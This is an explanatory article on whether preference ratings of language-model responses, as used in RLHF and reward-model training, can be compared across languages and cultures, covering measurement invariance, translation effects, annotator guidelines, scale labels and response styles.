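# Cross-lingual and cross-cultural comparability of preference ratings

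## What a preference rating measures and when two groups' ratings can be compared

A preference rating is a person's recorded judgement of how good a language model's response is, either on its own or compared with another. The people who give these ratings, paid or volunteer, are called annotators. Developers use preference ratings to train the models behind chatbots and to compare models. They now collect them in many countries and languages, which raises a problem that survey researchers have faced for decades. An annotator in Osaka and an annotator in Buenos Aires may both give a response 4 out of 5 even though one thinks it is better than the other does, or they may give it different scores even though they think it is equally good. Two groups' ratings are comparable for a given purpose if differences in the numbers reflect differences in what the annotators think of the responses, rather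 than differences in how they use the scale, how researchers recruited them or how a translator rendered the text.

### From the annotator to the language model

The standard way of training a model on preference ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in three steps. Annotators first compare or rate responses. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict those ratings. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model, which takes the annotators' place in scoring a very large number of responses that no person has read.

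A standard reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, with no input for the annotator's country. Its training usually uses the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that an annotator picks the first. If annotators in one country rate everything high, or rarely use the ends of the scale, the score can reflect that habit as if it were a feature of the responses. Whether this happens depends a good deal on the rating format.

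In a pointwise rating, the annotator scores one response on a scale. For *CARE* (2025), a project on cultural awareness in several languages, annotators ranked the responses to a question and then scored each from 1 to 10. The instructions described each pair of scores (7 and 8 meant a mostly accurate response with good detail), and annotators were supposed to score a response below 6 if it contained wrong information. A slider is a pointwise rating with much finer steps, commonly from 0 to 100.

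In a plain pairwise comparison, the annotator only picks the better of two responses. Participants from India, Brazil and Japan did this for *PLURAL* (2026), without knowing which model had written which response. Annotators can also choose among more than two responses. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each picked a favourite from four, reading everything in their local languages. In the last format, comparison with stated strength, the annotator picks the better response and rates how much better it is, for instance from "about the same" to "much better". This recovers some of the information lost in a bare choice, but it also reintroduces a rating scale and most of the problems that a bare choice avoids.

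### A shift, a stretch and some thresholds

A small model shows where that trouble comes from. Call the quality that an annotator feels a response to have *u*. The annotator has to turn this feeling into a position *x* on the rating scale:

*x* = *a* + *b* · *u* + noise

The shift *a* is how high the annotator marks regardless of the response. The stretch *b* is how much the mark changes when the felt quality changes by one unit, so a large *b* turns small differences in felt quality into large differences in marks. Both depend on the annotator's group. The noise is the part of the mark that would change if the same person rated the same response again. This is a simplified version of the model that survey researchers use to compare countries. Baumgartner and Weijters, in *Methodological issues in cross-cultural research*, write it with a separate intercept (the *a*) and loading (the *b*)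 for each group.

Annotators cannot report *x* directly because the scale offers only a few ratings, such as five or ten. A set of thresholds divides the range of *x* into intervals, one for each rating. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a guide to analysing ratings in human-computer interaction research, describes how the rating rises by one each time *x* passes a threshold. The thresholds may be unevenly spaced, so the step from 2 to 3 may represent a larger change in *x* than the step from 4 to 5.

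An invented example shows the effect. Two groups feel exactly the same about five responses and use the same 1 to 5 scale, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Group 2 marks higher in general and spreads its marks less. Leaving out the noise, the ratings come out like this:

| Felt quality *u* | Group 1 (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) | Group 2 (*a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 |
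| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean rating | 3.0 | 3.8 |

Group 2 appears to be 0.8 of a point more satisfied, although none of its annotators are actually more satisfied. They also give the two worst responses the same rating, so the data don't show which of the two they prefer.

*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) reports how listeners in Japan, Argentina and Italy rated AI-generated clips. Each listener gave 36 ratings, which averaged 2.69 in Japan, 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. Only 26% of the Japanese ratings were at either end of the scale, compared with 48% in Argentina and 47% in Italy. A tendency to give higher and more central ratings would produce a difference between countries even if everyone heard the same thing. The means alone cannot show that the Japanese listeners had this tendency, since they might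 have found more in the music. But they gave higher ratings on both positive and negative descriptions, which is hard to explain by enjoyment and easy to explain if they used the scale differently.

The noise term can be large. In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who had given the same reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same prompt and response differed by at least 15 points, and judged 25 of them to be non-attitudes, meaning answers from someone with no real opinion to report and therefore no *u* to shift or stretch.

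In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators' inconsistency did not average out over many ratings as purely random noise would. People rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. If annotators in one country were less consistent than those in another, the resulting gap in ratings could be mistaken for a difference in opinion. However, demographic characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so there is no evidence yet that this happens.

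### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

An instrument has measurement invariance if it relates to what it measures in the same way in every group. Invariance has three levels, each of which includes the one before.

Configural invariance means that annotators in both groups have the same quality *u* in mind and the same considerations raise it, though *a*, *b* and the thresholds may all differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. If these readings differ between two countries, configural invariance fails because their annotators are rating different things under the same name. Asking people to rate the same response twice will not reveal the problem, since an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" is consistent.

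Metric invariance means that *b* is also the same, so that one step on the scale corresponds to the same change in felt quality in every group. In *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence*, van de Vijver (1998) gives the standard illustration of measuring temperature in Celsius in one place and in Kelvin in another. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both scales, but the readings can't be compared directly because the scales are offset by 273 degrees. This offset is known and can be subtracted, but van de Vijver notes that in the social sciences the offset is hardly ever known.

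Scalar invariance also requires *a* to be the same in both groups. If the scale has few categories, the thresholds must match too. Two people from different groups who feel the same about a response will then, on average, give it the same rating, so the groups' means can be compared.

Which degree a researcher needs depends on the claim.

| Claim | What it needs | Reason in the model |
|---|---|---|
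| "This annotator prefers A to B" | No invariance between groups; configural if the claim is to mean the same in both | One person's *a* applies to both responses, and any positive *b* keeps their order |
| "Group 1 cares more than group 2 about this difference" | Metric | The shift drops out of a difference between two ratings, the stretch does not |
| "Group 1 is more satisfied than group 2" | Scalar | Both the shift and the stretch enter into a mean |

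Survey researchers use the same rule. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition*, a psychological study in Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh, accepted metric invariance as sufficient because it compared relations between variables across the countries, not their mean scores.

The shift in the first row is the main argument for plain pairwise comparisons. Subtracting the position of B from the position of A removes the shift and leaves *b* · (*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>), plus noise. An annotator who marks everything high still has to choose one of the two responses. A shift can still arise if people in one group tend to pick whichever response comes first, but researchers can cancel that by varying the order.

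The second row is more demanding than it looks, for three reasons. First, the shift cancels out fully only if the scale has room at both ends. On the example's five-point scale, annotators in a group with a normal stretch but a shift of 1 give a 5 both to a response they feel is worth 1 and to one they feel is worth 2. Group 1 gave these responses a 4 and a 5. The second group appears indifferent between them only because the scale stops at 5.

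Choices between two responses are also hard to compare across groups. In *PLURAL*, evaluators chose the researchers' own model over the unmodified baseline with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, the last not significantly above chance. A share can be close to one half because evaluators are indifferent, because they are less careful, or because they have strong preferences but are evenly divided. Brazil's lower share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Brazilians care less than Indians about what the new model does better.

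The most fundamental difficulty is that felt quality has no natural unit. Doubling every *u* in a group and halving its *b* leaves the ratings unchanged, so the ratings alone can't show whether a group feels more strongly or uses more of the scale. Baumgartner and Weijters explain that, to get an estimate, the analyst fixes the loading of one item at 1 in every group and, to compare means, also sets that item's intercept equal across groups. The comparison then depends on the assumption that at least this item works the same way in every group. That assumption may be a good one, but it has to come from somewhere other than the ratings being compared.

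### Measuring responses by means of people

All of this theory comes from work on tests and questionnaires, which use items to measure people. To measure how depressed people are, a psychologist asks them about statements such as "I feel blue", an example from Fischer and Karl (2019), *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*. The statements are the instrument, and the person is what they measure. In preference data, the annotators are the instrument used to measure a response.

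The many-facet Rasch model belongs to a family of models for that arrangement. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies it to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions. In this model, the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks one category over the category just below it is the comment's hatefulness, minus the difficulty of the question, minus the severity of the rater, minus the threshold between the two categories. All four quantities are on one scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of model to ratings of summaries, with the quality of the summary in place of hatefulness. Severity is the shift *a* with its sign reversed, with a separate value for each rater. The model has no parameter for stretch, so it fits badly if one country's annotators keep to the middle of the rating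 scale. Rasch practitioners treat that misfit as information about the raters or the questions, not as a reason to change the model.

A group's severity can only be estimated if the groups have rated some of the same things. Suppose Hindi speakers rate Hindi responses and French speakers rate French ones, and the Hindi ratings are lower. Strict Hindi-speaking annotators and poor Hindi responses would produce identical data. Without shared items, the zero point of each group's scale is also arbitrary. To compare a scale built from human ratings with one built from language models' ratings, Sachdeva and Boudol first had to shift one scale so that a single question had the same value on both, and after that only distances were meaningful.

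With preference ratings, it is also harder to discard a bad part of the instrument. When an item works poorly in one country, Fischer and Karl suggest that the researcher may drop the item, the whole factor or, as a last resort, the sample. A questionnaire loses little when one statement is dropped, but dropping an annotator or a country that fits badly removes people whose preferences the ratings were supposed to represent.

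The main difficulty is probably that the Rasch model gives each comment one value for everybody. If annotators in one country find a certain kind of comment less hateful than other people do, after allowing for their general severity, the model treats that as a fault in the measurement. This is defensible for hate speech, at least if one believes that there is a single thing to measure, but much harder to defend for preferences. A difference between the responses Italians and Indians like may be exactly what a study is trying to find, and treating it as rater error assumes the answer. The problem is milder in questionnaire research, where a difference between countries in the trait and a difference in how one item works are at least separate parameters. In preference data, a group's taste for a particular response and its bias towards that response are the same term of the equation, and distinguishing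 them requires outside knowledge.

A preference rating is also often one overall number, whereas a questionnaire usually has several items for each quality. Factor analysis, the usual tool for checking configural invariance, needs at least three items per quality to test whether they are related in the same way in every country. The 1 to 10 score in *CARE* combines accuracy, relevance and detail, and nobody can tell from the score alone whether annotators in two countries weighted these alike.

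Some studies use responses to measure people, and the classical theory applies directly to these studies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* scored the responses in advance on value dimensions, such as traditional versus secular-rational, then placed each participant on a dimension by averaging the scores of the responses they chose. The responses serve as test items, so the question is whether each one is as "traditional" in Hindi as in French.

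### Why a gap between two countries has several explanations

Suppose that a model's responses average 4.1 in one country and 3.6 in another. There are at least five explanations:

- People in the two countries disagree about what makes a good response.
- They read different texts, because translation changed the prompts, the responses or the instructions.
- They use the scale differently.
- The researchers reached different sorts of people, say students in one country and professionals in the other.
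- The model answers worse in the second country's language, and the annotators there are right to mark it down.

In the model, ignoring the thresholds, a group's mean rating is *a* + *b* times its mean felt quality. Different scale use works through *a* and *b*. The other four explanations work mostly through felt quality, *u*, although a badly translated scale label moves the marks directly. So scalar invariance, the strictest of the three degrees, rules out different scale use but leaves most of the other explanations open. This is easy to miss because the literature describes scalar invariance as what justifies comparing means. It justifies treating a difference in means as a difference in felt quality, but it doesn't identify the cause of that difference.

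Cross-cultural survey research sorts the causes into three kinds of bias, according to where they enter. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) defines construct bias as a difference between cultures in the thing measured. Its example is happiness, which North Americans tend to find in personal achievement and East Asians more in their connections with other people. Similarly, when listeners rated 1,180 songs for emotion terms in five languages for *GlobalMood* (2025), ratings of "happy" correlated considerably less between countries than within them. Adding a constant to all of one country's ratings or spreading them out evenly does not change a correlation, so such differences cannot explain the gap. Either the translated words differ in meaning or the listeners hear happiness in different songs.

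Method bias is bias that comes from how a study was done. It can come from the sample, the instrument or the administration. Instrument bias includes response styles, which are tendencies to use a scale in a certain way whatever is being rated. Administration bias can come from unclear instructions or an interview in a language the respondent speaks poorly. Preference studies already show sampling problems. *PLURAL* also sought evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not find enough of them on Prolific, an online recruitment platform. In other countries, the people such a platform does supply may not be typical of the population.

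Item bias affects individual items. Van de Vijver describes a test question that asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live. The Swedish version translated "webbed feet" as "swimming feet", which largely gave away the answer. In preference data, the counterpart is a single prompt or response that has a problem in one language while the rest are fine.

Two of the five explanations fall outside this scheme because they are not biases. One is real disagreement. The other is worse answers in one language, if the annotators report them accurately, though these do mislead anyone who takes the lower mean for a stricter or less satisfied public. Questionnaires hardly have this problem because translators try to make each item the same in every language, whereas a language model's Hindi and French answers are generated separately, with no attempt to make them match.

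Which comparisons between groups remain valid depends on the kind of bias. Construct bias undermines all of them. A bias that is equally strong at all levels of quality, which van de Vijver calls uniform, shifts only the origin of the scale, so the groups' means cannot be compared but differences between ratings within each group still can. A nonuniform bias also changes the unit, so those differences cannot be compared either. Van de Vijver reports that, for single items, uniform bias is much more common in practice than nonuniform bias, which helps researchers who work with differences or plain choices. Comparing countries' means is harder, because a uniform bias that affects all items alike looks exactly like a real difference between countries, and Baumgartner and Weijters warn that statistical tests of invariance often miss it.

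Collecting more ratings of the same kind makes the estimated difference between two groups more precise but no less ambiguous. Including more countries can help a little, and Fischer and Karl advise against studies of only two groups because so many interpretations remain possible even when the method is sound. Comparability also doesn't carry over from one study to the next. Van de Vijver treats bias as a property of a particular comparison, not of an instrument, so a questionnaire may work well for comparing France with Germany but fail for France and China. Similarly, evidence that a rating scale works for annotators in Paris and Berlin doesn't show that it will work for annotators in Shanghai.

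## How translating prompts, responses and instructions changes the ratings

Researchers who want people in several countries to rate the same thing usually have to translate the rating materials, which may include the prompt, the candidate responses, the annotator guidelines and the scale labels. Any of these translations can change a rating even when the annotator's preferences stay the same. Translating a prompt or response changes what the annotator reads, and therefore the felt quality *u*. Guidelines influence which considerations count towards *u*. Labels don't affect *u*, but they move the thresholds that turn it into a number.

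### What happens to a prompt

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) wrote English prompts for *MENLO*, a dataset of rated responses in 47 language varieties. In one prompt, the user feels "stuck in neutral", like a car that is running but not in gear. A literal translation could suggest that the user's car has a fault. Annotators would then mark down a sympathetic response that they would have liked if they had known what the user meant.

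A prompt can also be hard to answer even when it is translated accurately, because it carries the assumptions of its source culture. Another MENLO prompt is about how to ask politely for a second helping of food at a friend's family gathering. This situation would be odd in a culture where hosts refill plates unasked and guests are expected to refuse gracefully. An annotator there might reasonably prefer a response that explains the custom to one that supplies the polite phrase. An annotator in the source culture would prefer the phrase, though the two might agree completely about what makes a response helpful.

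Some prompts depend on English itself. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) found several when they translated RewardBench, an English test of reward models, to build *M-RewardBench*, which covers 23 languages. One prompt asks for two rhymes for "moon", and the better response offers "soon" and "loon". In German, "moon" is *Mond* and "soon" is *bald*, which don't rhyme, so a correct translation makes the better response wrong. Another prompt asks for help with the grammar of a restaurant review, and a translator who writes well will remove the mistakes the response is supposed to correct. Gureja and colleagues dropped such prompts, along with coding tasks that machine translation handled badly.

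### What happens to a response

Translationese means the features that mark a text as a translation, such as word order that follows the source or idioms translated word for word. An accurate, grammatical sentence can still have them. Plain errors are a separate, cruder problem. In a German example from Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal's *CAPO* (2025), the machine translation calls a man a "Feigling und Turncoat", translating "coward" but leaving "turncoat" in English. A human editor changed "Turncoat" to *Verräter* (traitor).

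Translationese affects a rating only if annotators notice it, and they may miss features that a computer can count. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) had native speakers label German and Spanish sentences as translated or not, one at a time and without context, to learn which features people notice. The study also treats translationese as something language models can produce when they write directly in a language. This matters for any dataset with model-written responses, which can sound translated even if nobody translated them.

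Translation can also lose register (the level of formality) and the marking of politeness. English has one word for "you", while German has a familiar *du* and a polite *Sie*, and Japanese and Korean mark politeness in the verb. The English source often doesn't indicate which form to use, so the translator or translation system has to guess. Suppose an American and a Japanese annotator both find a piece of advice sensible, but the Japanese version uses the plain forms used with close friends. The American gives it a 4, and the Japanese annotator gives it a 3 because of those forms, which have no equivalent in the English text.

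### Three ways to build a multilingual set

The most direct method is to translate everything, as Gureja and colleagues did. RewardBench contains 2,985 English prompts, each with one response that people preferred and one they did not. The researchers translated these with Google Translate, checked the output and removed unsuitable items, which left about 2,870 per language. They kept the English labels, so the response that was better in English also counts as better in Hindi. Every language has the same content, which is as close as preference data comes to a translated questionnaire.

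To test how much the translation system mattered, Gureja and colleagues made a second version with NLLB 3.3B, which earlier work had found to be weaker than Google Translate. Reward models were 1 to 3% more accurate on the Google version, meaning they more often gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred in English. This modest effect was measured on reward models' scores with two machine translators, so it doesn't show how far people's ratings would move. Those might well move further in a pointwise format, where people rate each response alone, because in a pair both responses have been through the same system and much of the damage cancels out. Gureja and colleagues did not try human translations, but they suggest that Google Translate comes close to them in quality, which may be true for Spanish but is less certain for some of the other languages.

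They also asked native speakers to choose between the translated responses. Agreement with the English labels rose after the researchers had filtered and refined the data:

| Language | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

The paper attributes the rise in agreement to corrected labels rather than better translations. Most of the disagreements were on safety prompts, where annotators had chosen a helpful but harmful response over a refusal. The researchers classed these choices as annotation errors, discussed them with the annotators and corrected the labels. That is fair for testing whether reward models favour refusals. But the agreement is weak evidence that Hindi and English speakers prefer the same responses, because some of it came from telling annotators which response the test counted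 as correct.

Whitehouse and colleagues used an intermediate method, writing English templates with gaps for a nationality, a country or a holiday. Native speakers from each region translated the templates and filled the gaps with local examples, and language models then generated responses in each language. Annotators recruited by similar criteria rated the responses using detailed rubrics. The prompts make sense to readers in each region, and they can still be matched across languages because they come from the same templates.

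However, the items are no longer equal. In one template, a guest is helping a host family prepare for a local holiday and asks what the tasks symbolise. If the blank is filled with Christmas in one country and a less widely documented festival in another, models will probably answer the Christmas version better. Annotators in the second country would then be right to give lower ratings, without being any stricter. The English-speaking team that wrote the template also decided in advance what kind of thing is worth asking.

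Writing prompts directly in the target language avoids the problems of translating them. For *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025), fluent Indonesian speakers prepared 522 prompts. Five language models answered each one, and two groups of native speakers rated the responses for relevance and fluency and picked a favourite. The paper calls the dataset fully human-authored, but the mathematics and coding tasks are adapted from educational materials and online platforms, and the responses come from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which may introduce translationese of their own. Even so, the prompts are much more likely than translated ones to reflect the register and topics of Indonesian users.

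| Method | Shared between languages | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate everything (M-RewardBench) | Prompts, responses and the English labels | The same content everywhere, so differences can be traced item by item | Translationese throughout, and no topic that was missing from the English set |
| Translate and localise templates (MENLO) | The template and the rating task | Prompts that make sense locally | Items of unequal difficulty, with different responses |
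| Write natively (IndoPref) | Nothing, unless someone adds it | The language and concerns of local users | No common items to link the groups' scales |

Whether to translate depends on what is being compared. Finding out which of two models Indonesians prefer requires no items in common with other countries, so native prompts are clearly the best choice. Comparing how strictly Indonesian and French annotators rate requires both groups to rate the same responses, so some translation is unavoidable. Translation artefacts are also worst in this kind of comparison, because they become part of the measured difference between the groups.

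### A translated response against a native one

A pairwise comparison protects against an annotator who rates everything high, but not against a fault that only one of the responses has. If one response is a translation and the other comes from a native writer, annotators may pick the native one because it reads better, and the dataset will record this as a preference for its content.

The Bradley-Terry model shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that two responses are equally good in content but translation costs one of them an amount *d* in felt quality. The probability that an annotator picks the native response is then

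*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

With *d* = 1, the native response wins 73% of the time, although the contents are equally good. The value of *d* also varies with the language. If a translation system does well in German (*d* = 0.2) and badly in Hindi (*d* = 1), the native response wins 55% of the time in German and 73% in Hindi. A researcher could easily conclude that Hindi speakers have stronger preferences, even though only the translation quality differs.

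Replacing the annotators with an LLM judge does not remove the problem and may reverse it. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that judges favoured machine-translated text over human-written text, especially in languages with little training data.

One remedy is to show raters machine translations of both candidates. Wu and Piper (2026) did this in *Lessons Without Borders?*, where people surveyed in 14 languages read a story and chose the more fitting of two morals. Some morals came from people who shared the reader's language and region, others from people elsewhere. A Hungarian reader shown a Hungarian's own words next to a translation from Korean might have preferred the Hungarian moral only because it was in better Hungarian. So Wu and Piper translated every moral into another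 language before translating it into the language of the survey, and both candidates reached the reader as machine translations.

Readers still slightly preferred morals from their own culture. The control makes it hard to attribute this preference to one text being a translation and the other not. However, the effect was small, and each type of comparison rested on only 210 judgements, which gives a share near one half a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Texts translated the same number of times also may not be equally damaged. A Hungarian moral translated into Czech and back may recover more of its original phrasing than a Korean one translated into Hungarian through Czech, because it was originally worded in Hungarian. The control may also understate the preference, since translation can remove the turns of phrase that would have made a local moral appealing.

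A related problem is that, in an earlier part of the study, most participants wrote morals for stories they had read in machine translation. Wu and Piper argue that any effect of the translation should be uniform within a language group, because everyone in the group saw the same version. That is true, but such an effect can still be mistaken for a cultural difference when groups are compared.

They tested the effect of translation more directly by comparing how similar two readers' morals were when both had read the story in its original language and when both had read a translation. They found no significant difference (*p* = .213), but the standard error of that estimate was 0.021, about twice the difference in similarity between pairs of readers who shared a language and pairs who did not (about 0.01). Translation could therefore have had a larger effect than culture without the test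 detecting it.

Some preference data is meant to teach a model the difference between good and bad translation. The training data for CAPO, a method of tuning language models on preferences in several languages, comes from translators who corrected machine output. The corrected text is the preferred response, and the raw machine translation is the rejected one. There are 100 training pairs for each of eight languages, all translated from English. Pokharel and colleagues value such pairs because the human edits reflect judgements of correctness and fluency, so nobody has to invent labels.

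These preferences are sound as judgments of translations, but they don't show what speakers of eight languages want from a chatbot, because nobody chose between two pieces of advice or two ways of refusing a request. Not every pair is informative, since the preferred and rejected sentences are identical in the English-German pair that the paper prints as a sample. The strength of the signal also depends on the translation system. The two versions of a sentence differed more in Vietnamese, Arabic and Ukrainian than in the other languages, and the method separated them more clearly. The larger gap shows that editors changed more of the text, not that speakers of these languages have stronger preferences.

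### Guidelines as part of the instrument

How much a clumsy translation lowers a response's rating also depends on what annotators are told to reward. Under the guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons, annotators should ignore small grammatical errors and typos unless two responses look equally good. A prompt in *The Art of Asking* (2025), written for an LLM judge, makes naturalness the main criterion and warns against "translated-sounding" sentences. The HelpSteer3 guidelines favour an accurate but stilted response over a fluent one with a small factual error, while the other prompt probably favours the fluent one. An annotator who followed each set of instructions in good faith could therefore choose differently without any change in taste, so guidelines are as much a part of the measuring instrument as the rating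 scale.

HelpSteer3 also shows how guidelines can build an assumption about users into the ratings. Annotators score each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including coherence and clarity. They deduct points for a response in the wrong language according to how much this affects the user, and under the guidelines it is reasonable to assume that the user is fluent in English. An English answer to a Chinese prompt therefore loses 2 points, while a Japanese answer loses 4. The deduction carries over into the overall helpfulness score, and the difference between two responses' helpfulness scores guides how strongly annotators say they prefer one.

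Suppose two answers to a Chinese prompt would both deserve a 5, except that one is in the wrong language. If it is in English, its score drops to 3, which puts the Chinese answer on the border between "better" and "much better". If it is in Japanese, its score drops to 1, and the Chinese answer is clearly "much better". The English and Japanese answers are equally useless to a Chinese user who reads neither language.

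The assumption may suit this dataset, whose multilingual prompts come from people who had shared their ChatGPT conversations by April 2023, but it would suit a farmer in Sichuan much less well. An advantage of the rule is that annotators who follow it will agree with each other, but their agreement doesn't show that the ratings match users' experience. If researchers used the same guidelines in the Netherlands, where most people read English, and in a country where few do, the ratings would be equally consistent in both countries but would describe users' experience only in the Netherlands.

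Translating the guidelines can also change the ratings, even when the responses stay the same. Wiyono and colleagues tested this with language models as judges, translating all the instructions into Indonesian but leaving the responses unchanged. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human choices 69.84% of the time with English instructions and 63.45% with Indonesian ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement hardly changed, from 74.34% to 73.90%. Human raters may react quite differently, and many will understand a task better in their own language.

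### Labels that are not equally strong

Scale labels affect every rating. A five-point scale might run from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In colloquial French, *terrible* can mean "terrific", and *pas terrible*, literally "not terrible", means "not very good", so a competent translator will avoid the word. The translator may instead write *très mauvais*, "very bad", which is arguably milder than the English. French annotators would then give a 1 to responses that English speakers would give a 2.

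In the five-point example from the last section, Group 1's mean rating was 3.0. Suppose a translator translates the top label with a word closer to "flawless", and this raises the highest threshold from 1.5 to 2.5. The best response, with a felt quality of 2, now gets a 4 instead of a 5. The other four ratings stay the same, so the mean falls to 2.8. Adding 0.2 to every rating would restore the mean but make the four unchanged ratings wrong, so a researcher cannot correct for a mistranslated label by shifting every rating equally.

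Translation can also make the labels in the middle of a scale harder to tell apart. HelpSteer3's helpfulness labels run from "not helpful" through "slightly", "partially" and "mostly" to "perfectly helpful". English speakers can easily rank "slightly" below "partially", but the nearest equivalents in another language may be so close in meaning that annotators use the second and third ratings almost interchangeably. The HelpSteer3 guidelines describe each rating in a sentence or two, which should help if the descriptions keep their meaning in translation.

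Researchers can replace the scale's verbal labels with numbers, but numbers have associations too. In German schools 1 is the best grade, while in Russian schools it is 5. Telling raters which end of the scale is good will prevent outright reversals, but it doesn't tell them how good a response has to be to earn a 4.

### Back-translation and team translation

Back-translation is one of the two main procedures survey researchers use to check a translated questionnaire. One translator puts the text into the target language, and another, who has not seen the original, translates it back. Someone then compares the result with the original. The method is cheap, and researchers can use it without being able to read the target language. It works well for finding omissions, lost negations and words with a plainly different meaning.

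Back-translation tests whether the original can be recovered, not whether the translation works. A word-for-word translation is often the easiest to reverse, so the check can favour translationese. The familiar and the polite "you" both come back as "you". The French label *terrible* would come back as "terrible" and pass. The "swimming feet" in van de Vijver's question about the bird would very likely pass too, since that is the normal Swedish name and a good translator would turn it back into "webbed feet". The check would miss the clue because it compares the English versions, and the clue exists only in Swedish.

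In team translation, the discussion takes place in the target language. Two or more translators each prepare a draft, then review the drafts with someone who knows the subject and questionnaire design. A person with final responsibility settles any open points. The European Social Survey, which runs the same questionnaire in many countries, follows a similar procedure, and also tests the translation with respondents and records decisions in writing. A team can notice stilted sentences, choose the right level of politeness and identify content that doesn't fit local customs, such as a request for a second helping in a country where nobody would make one.

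A team cannot establish by discussion that two labels are equally strong, because that depends on how a large number of ordinary annotators use them. Its members are also bilingual professionals who know English well, so they may accept wording that a monolingual reader finds strange. The trial with respondents helps more with detecting strange wording than with establishing that labels are equally strong.

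No team could review all 66,787 items in M-RewardBench this way, so it makes sense to reserve the procedure for the guidelines, the labels and any responses that several groups will rate, and to check only a sample of the remaining prompts and responses. Guidelines and labels are short, and a mistake in them affects every rating in a language, whereas a mistake in one prompt affects only the ratings of that prompt.

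### When the language itself changes the answer

Even a perfect translation might not make the ratings comparable, because people can answer differently in different languages. Ramírez-Esparza, Gosling and colleagues (2006), in *Do Bilinguals Have Two Personalities?*, gave Spanish-English bilinguals a personality questionnaire in both languages. The same people described themselves as more extraverted, agreeable and conscientious in English than in Spanish. These differences were in the same direction as those between English speakers in the United States and Spanish speakers in Mexico, and further analyses suggested that poorly translated items did not cause the bilinguals' differences.

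In *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, Harzing (2005) studied students in seven countries, some of whom answered in English and others in their native language. On many questions, the differences between countries were considerably smaller among students who answered in English.

Neither study involved ratings of chatbot responses, so the size of the effect on those ratings is unknown. It is fairly common, though, for annotators to work partly in English. HelpSteer3's multilingual annotators, for example, read prompts and responses in Korean or French but had to justify their choices in English. Keeping the guidelines and labels in English would avoid all the translation problems described above. If Harzing's result carries over, it would also make the countries' ratings look more alike, partly by hiding differences that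 the annotators would have expressed in their own languages.

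## Response styles: acquiescence, extreme and midpoint responding across cultures

Even with perfect translation and equally strong scale labels, annotators in two countries may rate the same response differently out of habit. Some people agree with almost anything, some favor the ends of a scale, and others rarely choose anything but the middle. Survey researchers have measured these response styles in dozens of countries, almost always on questionnaires.

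### Three habits in ten answers

Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Extreme responding is a preference for the ends of the scale, and midpoint responding is a preference for the middle. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2012) list eight styles in their review, including a habit of disagreeing, but these three are among the most studied.

The usual index of acquiescence is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree, across many statements that are unrelated or contradict each other. The index of extreme responding is the share of answers at either end of the scale, and the index of midpoint responding is the share in the middle. In this invented example, an annotator rates ten statements about chatbots from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The two statements in each row express opposing views.

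| Statement | Answer | Opposite statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It should give its own opinion | 4 | It should keep its opinions to itself | 4 |
| Its answers should be short | 5 | Its answers should go into detail | 3 |
| It should joke with users | 4 | It should stay serious | 4 |
| It should refuse medical questions | 2 | It should answer medical questions | 5 |
| It should address users formally | 3 | It should address users casually | 4 |

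The annotator agrees seven times, disagrees once and picks the middle twice. Acquiescence is therefore 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and extreme and midpoint responding are both 0.2. Someone who agreed with one statement in each row and disagreed with the other would score 0 on acquiescence. Without the opposite statements, agreeing seven times out of ten might just show that the annotator likes what the statements describe.

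Pairing contradictory statements helps separate acquiescence from real opinion, but it doesn't do the same for extreme or midpoint responding. A person who answers 5 to one statement and 1 to its opposite in all five pairs gets the maximum score for extreme responding, whether out of habit or because they hold five strong opinions. Researchers therefore ask about many unrelated topics, since few people feel strongly about all of them.

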